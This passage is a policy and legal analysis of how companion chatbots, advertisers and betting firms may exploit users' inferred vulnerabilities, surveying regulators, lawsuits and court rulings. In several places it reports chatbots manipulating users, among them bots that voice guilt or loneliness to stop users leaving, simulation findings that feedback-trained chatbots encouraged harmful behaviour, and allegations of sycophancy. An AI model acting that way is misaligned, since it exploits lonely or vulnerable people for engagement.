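In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions. One was a plan for keeping out under-18s, for which the Garante suggested software that analyses users' language. This would involve analysing conversations more closely, although the Garante was worried about the chatbot's effect on vulnerable people. Luka responded with a mechanism that asks people to confirm their age again when they identify themselves as minors.

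Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records Luka's argument that it did not collect special-category data, because users shared such information spontaneously, and that sharing it amounted to explicit consent. Other chatbot companies could make the same argument, though it is weak. Someone who tells a chatbot about their depression wants a reply, but has not agreed to every later use of the message.

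Luka also said that it improved its model by training it on users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "offensive", their ratings of conversations as happy, neutral or sad, and short snippets for context, all with identifying details removed. Removing these details protects privacy to some extent, but it does not stop a model from learning which replies please dependent users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback. The Garante did not find that Replika did so.

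The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the decision, lists breaches concerning the legal basis for processing, transparency and data protection by design. The 2023 order had also cited Article 9, on special-category data, but the final list of breaches does not include it. The fine therefore did not settle Luka's argument about consent or whether the app had exploited anyone's emotional state. Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release, announced a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model.

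Luka appealed. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* reports that in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI almost entirely on a procedural point, with consequences for how national regulators handle cross-border cases. Luka may try a similar argument, since it had told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands.

### What the FTC asked

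The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Such orders let the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the FTC asked the companies how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The resolution authorising the inquiry also covers how companies collect and handle data. The questions were well chosen, because the answers could show whether a company rewards its chatbot for longer conversations and whether it checks how those conversations affect people. But the inquiry focuses mainly on children and teenagers, and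 the FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

The FTC has since turned to wider questions of AI safety. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes an investigation that became public in September 2026, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports formal demands for information in October. This work may leave the agency less time to examine how chatbots handle goodbyes with users.

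### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It defines them largely by features that let a system learn about someone: remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises the law's two duties, which protect users of any age. The operator must regularly tell users that they are not talking to a human, and must have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law does not restrict how the chatbot uses what it remembers.

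California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line when they express such thoughts, and the operator must publish its details.

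Operators that know a user is a minor must also say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. They must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

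An early version of SB 243 would also have required operators to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or otherwise encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The remaining provisions deal with deception and emergencies, so an operator can comply with all of them and still design a chatbot to keep a lonely adult talking.

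### The bans on manipulative engagement

In March 2026, Washington and Oregon enacted laws that restore part of the missing rule. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes them as a next generation of laws that extends to design and the optimisation of engagement. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

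Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the law's list of these techniques includes imitating a romantic partnership and asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The list also includes expressing loneliness or guilt when someone tries to end a conversation, a tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular companion apps.

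A list of banned tactics is much easier to enforce than a general ban on exploitation. An investigator can read the transcript and see whether the chatbot asked a teenager for money to keep their friendship going. Nobody has to prove that the company had inferred a weakness or that the teenager would otherwise have decided differently. But the list covers only the tactics legislators know about, and a model trained on engagement may learn others.

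The larger limit on Washington's ban is age. It applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Oregon also requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with under-age users. Adults in Washington are reminded that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours. These reminders may not help a 70-year-old widower who knows he is talking to software but still pays to keep it from "leaving".

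The invented shopping app is for adults, so neither ban would apply. A bot that only answered questions about orders would fall outside California's law too. New York's law might cover the app if the company added a friendly assistant that remembered people's troubles and asked about them. But the company could comply by providing notices and a suicide protocol, and still use the impulsivity score to time its offers.

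Users can sue under all three West Coast laws, according to FPF's *The Rest of the West*. No federal law appears to have displaced these laws or New York's. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the order exempted child-safety rules from the planned legislation. If Congress passed such legislation, the duties that also protect adults would be more likely to be overridden than the bans on manipulating children.

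### Lawsuits that end before judgment

No court has found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records up to 25 October 2026. The most important ruling came in a Florida lawsuit in which Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, had caused her 14-year-old son's death.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included missing age checks and reporting tools.

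That distinction is hard to apply to emotional manipulation. A missing age check is plainly a defect in the app. When a character begs a teenager not to leave, the words are expression, but the tendency to produce them may come from how the company trained the model. Garcia and many other claimants settled before a jury trial, and Garcia's case ended in October 2026 without a decision on the speech question.

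Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. On 12 October 2026 its maker filed for bankruptcy, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company wants to sell the business.

A buyer might want the company's records of private conversations. Two days after the filing, a large group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a reservation of rights, not an objection to a particular sale. Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy ruled out transferring personal data, a court can approve the transfer only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. But many policies already allow transfers in a sale,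 which weakens this safeguard considerably.

States have also begun suing OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a further suit alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

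The emphasis on safety claims makes sense because a state trying to prove deception can compare what OpenAI told parents with what the company knew, while proving manipulation would require evidence about training and about what happened to users. If the states win on deception, OpenAI may have to change its statements more than its models.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has the broadest rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in late December 2025, and five government bodies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July.

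The draft applied to AI products that imitate human thought and communication and engage people emotionally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this might cover only companion apps or virtually every chatbot. The final definition refers to "sustained emotional interactions", as translated in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). The word "sustained" probably excludes an assistant that is merely polite, but a general chatbot that someone confides in every night could still qualify.

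The draft went well beyond the American laws on manipulation. It prohibited harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation and using "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make psychological control or addiction a design goal. These rules applied regardless of the user's age, disability or diagnosis, so they would have protected impulsive or lonely adults whom the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not cover.

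The draft would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. If someone explicitly threatened suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The service had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

The final measures follow the same general approach. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classifies Article 10, which covers the capabilities providers must have, as a design requirement. A similar provision in the draft required providers to be able to protect mental health, guide emotional boundaries and warn of dependence. For minors, the final version bans content that could trigger extreme emotional reactions or encourage unsafe behaviour, according to Xinhua's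 *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

The second assessment can cover people who have used the chatbot for months. The 100,000 threshold would apply to a companion app long before the EU's duties for the largest platforms did, but officials may not be able to examine so many reports in depth. Under close monitoring, users who expect a stranger to read their messages and telephone a relative may also stop confiding in the chatbot, or never admit how bad they feel.

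### Adverts based on conversations

Companion apps earn most of their money from subscriptions. Advertising gives the largest chatbot companies a different reason to learn about their users, because what people confide can help determine what other companies advertise to them.

Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the adverts and posts they see on its apps. Someone who chats about hiking may see adverts for boots. The only way to opt out is to not use the assistant. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people adverts. It did not at first introduce the change in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

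The list of exclusions closely resembles the special categories in European data protection law, and like them it omits loneliness, grief, debt and impulsiveness. A person who asks Meta AI how to hide a credit card bill from their spouse has revealed a weakness without necessarily mentioning an excluded subject.

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that adverts would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users could turn personalisation off. It also said it would not show adverts near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, or to users who said they were under 18 or whom its software predicted to be under 18.

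OpenAI's exclusion mainly governs where adverts appear, so it should keep an advert for sleeping pills from appearing below a conversation about despair. The exclusion is less clear about whether something a user revealed in that conversation can affect the adverts they see days later, when they ask about holidays. The separation between adverts and answers is more useful, because a chatbot that recommended a product in its own voice after weeks of friendly conversation would be far more persuasive than a labelled box. Outsiders would struggle to check this separation, because they cannot see what the chatbot would have told the same user if OpenAI sold no adverts.

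Regulators' response has been limited. A coalition of American advocacy groups asked the FTC in October 2025 to stop Meta's plan, but the FTC did not publicly intervene before the plan took effect. In January 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about the risks of advertising in chatbots. In the EU, the Digital Services Act's limits on adverts based on profiling probably do not apply to a chatbot that does not publish its users' posts, so regulators would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

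To keep adverts away from conversations about topics such as depression, both companies also need software that recognises those topics.

### Detecting distress without exploiting it

New York's law works only if the provider notices that a user is suicidal. Washington's also requires protocols for identifying eating disorders, as MultiState points out, and the Chinese draft extended detection to dependence. These duties require companies to infer some of the weaknesses that other rules are meant to stop them exploiting. The two kinds of rules are compatible, just as a doctor can be required to diagnose an addiction and forbidden to sell the patient drugs. But chatbot companies mostly lack the duties of confidentiality that doctors have.

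Large companies already estimate how many of their users show signs of psychological vulnerability. In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was over a million people a week. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Publishing these figures was useful, but a company that can measure attachment could also, in principle, train its chatbot to increase it.

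A detector's errors matter more when its results are stored. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. Showing all 11,335 the number of a crisis line has almost no downside and may save lives. Storing the label "suicidal" in their accounts is more serious, because it would be wrong for nearly nine out of ten of them.

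The state laws do very little to restrict how operators reuse the signs of distress they detect in users. California's annual reports must contain no personal information about users, so an operator can comply by counting referrals. But SB 243 does not require the operator to delete the flag behind each referral, and does not prohibit using it to choose an advert or train a model to hold users' attention. New York's law does not address reuse either. Other laws partly fill the gap. Washington's 2023 health privacy law covers health information that a company has inferred with an algorithm, and requires consent for uses beyond those needed to provide the service. In Europe, the GDPR's limits on purpose and on health data would make it hard for a company that detected distress for safety reasons to justify reusing the result for marketing.

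The Chinese draft dealt with reuse more directly. It let users delete their conversation history, restricted sharing it with third parties, and required separate consent before a provider could train models on conversations or sensitive personal information.

How much user data a provider needs to keep depends on what it has to detect. A single message can reveal a suicide threat, so software can classify it, show the crisis line and discard the classification. Dependence appears only over time, in longer sessions, later nights and fewer mentions of other people, so a provider has to keep a history of each user's behaviour to detect it. A legal duty to detect dependence therefore requires a more detailed psychological record than a duty to respond to emergencies, and that record needs stricter limits on reuse. Gambling regulators face the same problem when they tell betting companies to watch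 for signs of harm.

Deleting everything would also delete the flags, which can be evidence of what a company knew. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Without those records, the family would have found it much harder to argue that the company had detected the danger and failed to act. A rule could let providers keep such flags for safety investigations and legal claims but bar advertising and engagement teams from using them, though none of the four state laws does this.

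## 2025 and 2026: The Sky Betting case and gambling law

An online betting company records every bet, deposit and login, so it can usually see an addiction develop in more detail than a betting shop can. In Britain it must use those records to look for signs of harm, but its marketing staff can also use them to predict who is likely to bet again soon. A former customer sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data for marketing, and his case has produced probably the most detailed public account of how a company profiled someone with an addiction.

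### What Sky recorded and predicted

The courts call the claimant RTM to protect his privacy. By his own account, he gambled compulsively in 2017 and 2018, mostly with Sky. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that he lost more than £45,000 over ten years. According to Bailiwick Express, he told the High Court that he had run out of money, was repaying loans, gambled any winnings straight away and had started to think about suicide.

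RTM used his legal right to see his data to find out how Sky had profiled him. Sky kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. They included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value". Sky used this data to build propensity models, which predict what someone is likely to do next. According to Decision Marketing, one model predicted which people who bet outside matches would also bet during them, and another predicted which bingo players would try side games. Others flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a particular game, which a clinician might have treated as a warning sign, so that Sky could improve its offers to them.

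Sky began marketing to RTM directly on 28 July 2017 and sent him about two emails a day. In August 2018 it selected him for 114 email campaigns, some with offers he had to accept quickly. It also monitored how customers responded and used the results in later marketing.

Sky had a mechanism for withholding marketing from customers at risk of harm, but it never flagged RTM. The judge found that its financial triggers were set too high for a man of his means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Sky's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might be among those most at risk. Sky eventually suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons around the start of 2019, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). Neither court decided whether Sky should have recognised his addiction sooner.

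### Whether an addict can consent

Under the UK's electronic privacy rules, a company generally needs consent to place cookies on someone's device or send them marketing emails. Sky said RTM had consented. When he activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies. He received no marketing at first, but according to Sky's records, he changed his preferences on 26 July. In March 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Sky began asking its customers to agree again. According to its records, on 6 April RTM ticked two boxes under the terms and conditions and two under the privacy notice, then chose to keep his marketing preferences. He could not remember doing so, and said he would have ticked the boxes to make the text go away.

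On 23 January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled that this was not valid consent. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) sets out the three things she considered: what RTM understood and wanted, how freely he had decided, and what evidence Sky had of his consent. Under her approach, someone who does not bother to read a privacy notice has freely chosen to remain ignorant, and their click can still count as valid consent. RTM had not read the notices either, but the judge found that his clicks were closely connected to his craving to gamble and so were not free enough.

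She accepted that RTM had the legal capacity to consent and had wanted, perhaps even craved, the emails. She also thought Sky's 2018 process was reasonably robust for customers in general. She called the decision possibly "a fine balance" and limited it to his circumstances and the period in question. But by her reasoning, a company could break the law by emailing an addict it had no way of recognising.

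### The reversal

On 21 April 2026, three Court of Appeal judges unanimously overturned her decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*. Lord Justice Warby wrote that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box, and that courts must judge it objectively. The company still has to prove that the consent was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. That depends on what it told people, what choice it offered them and the general relationship between the two sides, not on an individual customer's compulsion. A pre-ticked box fails because people can leave it ticked without noticing. An employer may struggle to show that its staff agreed freely, because it has power over them.

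Warby's main concern was that no company could ever be sure of complying with the High Court's test, because even the best consent screen cannot rule out that a user is addicted. Companies that sell alcohol would face the same problem, as would any business whose customer was secretly being blackmailed. He also objected that the High Court had measured the "quality" of consent without making the scale or the threshold clear.

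These are good reasons not to hold a company liable for an addiction it could not detect, but they are less convincing if the company knew. Sky and the Information Commissioner, who intervened to assist the court, both accepted that consent might not be free if the company knew or ought to have known about a customer's gambling problem. The court rejected this exception, and so interpreted consent more favourably to companies than Sky had proposed. Warby thought the exception would require companies to prove a negative, either that the customer's judgement was unimpaired or that they could not have known it was impaired. A betting company that already monitors customers for harm could do this more easily than most businesses, but he wanted a single test of consent for all businesses.

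The High Court had also found the profiling unlawful, because in RTM's case its only purpose was marketing, to which he had not validly consented. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding too. It added that there was no evidence Sky had used cookies to personalise the emails, since Sky built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Sky argues that its legitimate interests justify the profiling. At the trial, its barrister conceded that a gambling company cannot rely on those interests to market to a problem gambler if it has "grounds to know" of the problem. The High Court did not find that Sky had such grounds, so it remains undecided whether the profiling was lawful.

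### Fairness as another route

*Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* (Lopez, 2026) presents the ruling as settling the standard for consent to marketing. Lopez's law firm represented Sky. The ruling does not clearly permit gambling companies to target addicts, because Warby suggested two other ways the law might protect them. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, a later click might not be "unambiguous" consent. Using the customer's data might also be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that their ability to choose was compromised. A court assessing fairness could consider whether the company had broken a Gambling Commission code for protecting vulnerable people.

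Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), thinks these remarks, though not binding on later courts, may have made it possible to argue from fairness instead of consent. Fairness suits the problem better because someone may click a consent button long before an addiction develops, whereas the fairness principle applies every time the company uses their data. Sky's 114 campaigns in August 2018 could therefore have been unfair even if RTM had validly consented that April. The words "should have known" also matter, because without them a company could protect itself by keeping evidence of harm away from its marketing staff.

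If a user of the hypothetical shopping app clearly agreed to personalised offers, their impulsivity would not invalidate that consent. The company's own calculation of the score would support a fairness claim, but a court might doubt that a score of 80 shows that the user's ability to choose was compromised. Gambling law would not help the user, because a shop has no gambling licence and no duty to look for harm.

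The Court of Appeal sent RTM's case back to the High Court, which has yet to decide his claims of unfairness and other data protection breaches. Neither court ruled on his argument that data revealing a gambling addiction are special-category data. His fairness claim concerns Sky's privacy notices, so he may have to amend it to use Warby's suggestion.

RTM also asked the UK Supreme Court to hear an appeal, and the court granted permission in part on 28 September 2026. The court's case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues. The first is whether consent has any subjective element. The other two are procedural, and one is when an appeal court can send a case back to a different judge. The summary does not specify which issues the court will hear, or when.

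No court has decided whether the marketing made RTM gamble more. He had an active account for about three months before the emails began, so comparing his betting before and after 28 July 2017 might help answer the question. But if he turned the marketing on because he already wanted to gamble more, his betting would probably have risen anyway. If Sky withheld some campaigns from a random group of customers to measure the effect on profit, those records would be much better evidence.

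The Information Commissioner had already reprimanded Sky in September 2024, on a much narrower ground. For about seven weeks in early 2023, the company had used advertising cookies to process people's data without their consent. Decision Marketing reports that code on the Sky Bet website had allowed about 40 third-party marketing cookies. The regulator found no evidence that Sky had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. An investigator can find an unauthorised cookie by visiting the website, but would need the company's models and campaign records to investigate targeting. The reprimand covered a period several years after RTM's gambling, so it neither supports nor contradicts his account.

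### The duty to look for harm

One aim of Britain's Gambling Act 2005 is to protect vulnerable people from being "harmed or exploited by gambling". The Gambling Commission licenses operators and sets the detailed rules. Since September 2022, it has required online operators to monitor how much customers spend, how long they play, how their behaviour changes and what they say to customer service. The operator must respond to signs of harm, for instance with a message, a phone call or a limit on the account, and then check whether its response worked. If it finds "strong indicators of harm", it must stop marketing to the customer and prevent them from taking up new bonuses.

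Suppose a man who usually bets £10 on Saturdays deposits £50 four times between midnight and three on a Tuesday morning, each time just after losing. A model built to detect harm should flag the late hour, the repeated deposits and the chasing of losses. A marketing model that predicts who will deposit again may rate him highly for the same reasons. Whether he gets a phone call about his gambling or ten free spins depends on which model takes priority and where the company has set its threshold.

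The Commission leaves each operator to define "strong indicators" in its own procedures, and a badly chosen threshold can miss the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an operator stops marketing to anyone who loses £2,000 in a month. It would stop marketing to someone who earns £15,000 a month and loses £2,500, about 17% of their income, but not to someone who earns £1,800 and loses £900, half their income. The High Court criticised Sky's triggers on similar grounds. An operator could avoid this problem by setting the threshold as a percentage of income, but it would then need to know or estimate what its customers earn.

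Operators also have a strong financial reason to set the threshold high. According to Front Office Sports, Baltimore's lawsuit against DraftKings and FanDuel cites a 2020 House of Lords report, which found that 5% of users produce 60% of online gambling profits. If so, the average member of that 5% is about 28 times as profitable as the average other customer. Many of them may be wealthy people with no addiction, and a company that wrongly stops marketing to one of them gives up far more profit than it would with an ordinary customer.

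The Commission has added rules that leave less to operators' judgement. Since February 2025 operators have had to check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. These checks would catch some people of modest means, but could miss someone like RTM who is still repaying his loans. Since May 2025 operators have needed customers' separate consent to marketing for each type of gambling and each channel, such as email or text. Since January 2026 they have also been banned from offering promotions that require customers to try more than one type, such as sports betting and slots. The last two rules restrict the kind of cross-selling for which Sky used its propensity models.

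People can also use GAMSTOP to exclude themselves from every licensed gambling website at once, and operators must not send marketing to anyone who has done so. Even this clear rule works only if companies keep their mailing lists up to date. In 2022 the Commission fined Sky £1.17 million for emailing an offer of free spins to more than 41,000 customers who had excluded themselves.

Data protection law also limits the reuse of data, which helps keep harm detection separate from marketing, but the marketing department may not need the harm score. It can train its own model on the same bets and deposits. The Commission's ban on bonuses applies only once a customer shows strong indicators of harm, and someone just below that threshold may be both at considerable risk and unusually likely to accept an offer.

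### Whether customers can sue over missed warnings

An operator that breaches the Commission's rules can lose its licence, but the breach does not by itself give the customer a right to compensation. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim by the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in April 2021. They argued that Betfair's failure to intervene had worsened his gambling disorder and contributed to his death. An inquest in 2023 had heard that Betfair's algorithm rated him as low risk. The coroner concluded that he had a gambling disorder, but the High Court was not satisfied of this on the evidence before it.

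According to *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care* (Andrews, 2026), Mr Justice Swift held that an operator has a duty of care only if psychiatric injury is foreseeable. This would probably require the operator to know of a diagnosis, or of behaviour so extreme that it showed a total lack of control. Barristers from Andrews's chambers represented the company. In the trade press, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) similarly reports a lawyer's opinion that the ruling limits when an operator can be held to have known of a disorder.

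Under this test, an operator could have good statistical grounds for concern about a customer and still owe them no duty of care in negligence. Suppose its software estimates a 60% chance that the customer has a gambling disorder. That estimate is not a diagnosis, and the customer may be losing money steadily without any extreme behaviour.

The family also argued that the Commission's rules should help define the duty of care. Swift disagreed, because the rules cover a much wider range of harm and are not precise enough for civil claims, and because Parliament had distinguished a breach of them from civil liability. Warby suggested that a court could consider a breach of the rules when judging whether data processing was fair. If later courts agree, the rules might help a customer more in a claim over data processing than in a negligence claim.

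Claimants who establish a duty still have to prove that the breach caused their losses. William Hill failed to close a compulsive gambler's account when he asked it to, but he lost his case in 2008 because the courts concluded that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. The same argument could limit RTM's compensation, since he also gambled elsewhere.

### The American lawsuits

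American sports betting companies have no nationwide duty to monitor customers for harm. In April 2025 Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, accusing them of using customers' data to find and exploit problem gamblers. According to Front Office Sports, Baltimore was the first American city or state to sue sportsbooks for targeting such customers. FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, also owns Sky Betting and Betfair.

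The complaint in City of Baltimore (2025) cites people who felt DraftKings and FanDuel had targeted them even after they said they were losing control and could not pay their mortgages. It also alleges that another Flutter company scored customers on "their propensity to gamble and susceptibility to marketing", according to IBJ's *Lawsuit accuses DraftKings, FanDuel of driving ‘compulsive gambling’*. A score for susceptibility to marketing would be an unusually explicit inference of vulnerability. But the allegation concerns FanDuel's sister company, so Baltimore would still have to show what DraftKings and FanDuel did with their own data. The city argues that the two companies could have used that data to cut off customers in trouble or encourage them to gamble less, as companies do to some extent in Britain.

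Baltimore relies on a local consumer protection ordinance that bans "unfair, abusive, or deceptive" trade practices. The word "abusive" may be particularly useful because in federal consumer finance law it includes taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests. That is close to exploiting an inferred vulnerability, but a court would have to decide whether the word means the same in the ordinance.

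So far the two sides have mostly argued over which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court and wanted a judge there to dismiss it, according to Gambling Harm's *DraftKings, FanDuel Fight To Keep Baltimore Lawsuit In Federal Court*. In November 2025 Judge Stephanie Gallagher sent it back to Maryland state court. The Daily Record's *Baltimore’s lawsuit against DraftKings sent back to state court* (2025) reports that everyone involved thinks the city has an advantage there. No court appears to have ruled on the main allegations.

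Two bettors in Philadelphia are instead suing DraftKings and FanDuel over how their betting apps work. Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* (2026) reports that Christopher Sage and Terry Thompson say they lost hundreds of thousands of dollars after notifications and other features enticed them to bet. They particularly object to microbets, which are bets on small events within a game, such as the next play. Their claims include defective design, negligence and failure to warn. They are also suing the National Football League and Genius Sports, which supplies data for the bets. All four defendants have asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). DraftKings and FanDuel argue that earlier rulings established that they have no duty to protect customers in this way.

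There is precedent for that defence. In 2010 Indiana's Supreme Court rejected a claim by Jenny Kephart, who had lost $125,000 in one night at a casino. She alleged that the casino knew she was a compulsive gambler and still enticed her with free transport, meals and a hotel room. The court held that the casino had no duty to refrain from enticing her, partly because the state already had a scheme that let people exclude themselves from casinos. Courts in other states do not have to follow that decision, but it shows that even proof that a casino knew of a customer's compulsion may not be enough for a negligence claim.

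Claims about false promises have a better chance. In November 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey let gamblers pursue fraud claims that DraftKings promotions misled them about the rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings Unable to Stop New Jersey Gamblers' Fraud Lawsuit* (2025). The gamblers can try to prove this by comparing an offer's wording with its terms, without showing that the company knew anyone was addicted.

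The SAFE Bet Act, a bill in Congress, would ban sportsbooks from using AI to track individuals' gambling habits or create personalised promotions. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, but it has not become law. The ban on personalised promotions would prohibit the conduct Baltimore alleges without requiring proof that a customer was addicted. The ban on tracking would need an exception for safer gambling, because British operators use the same kind of tracking to detect harm.

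## November 2026: The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Like the SAFE Bet Act, the EU's Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal. The European Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and it will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, probably with changes. It would replace the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter of new rules on "digital fairness".

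### From the review to the proposal

In October 2024 the European Commission published a "fitness check" of the 2005 Directive and two other consumer laws. According to the memorandum attached to the Commission's proposal, the check found that the laws were still necessary but had gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affected consumers and businesses. The reviewers were worried about several practices, including advertising that exploits people's personal problems, money trouble or low moods.

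The review also found that 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. CIPL fairly stresses the word "impression". People can rarely see why they received an offer, so the figure measures suspicion. The share of consumers actually targeted this way could be lower, or it could be higher because a well-timed offer can look like a coincidence.

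In September 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told Michael McGrath, her choice for consumer protection commissioner, to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The Commission consulted the public in 2025. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission was considering action on advertising and pricing that target vulnerabilities. The proposal contains a specific rule for pricing but none for advertising.

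Before proposing a law, the Commission compares the options in an impact assessment. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by EDRi policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), reports that the assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The estimate covers everything from subscriptions to influencers, so it does not show how much of this harm comes from companies inferring people's weaknesses.

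### A broader definition of vulnerability

The 2005 Directive protects people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would change the list to disability, age, credulity, or a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as belonging to a category, can make people vulnerable.

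The new words come from the Directive's rules on aggressive practices, where they apply only to a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". Article 5(3) would require only that the trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability. That is a considerable change for systems that learn by trial and error. A company whose model sends more offers to bereaved people, without labelling them as bereaved, can plausibly deny that it was aware of anyone's grief, but it would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the effect.

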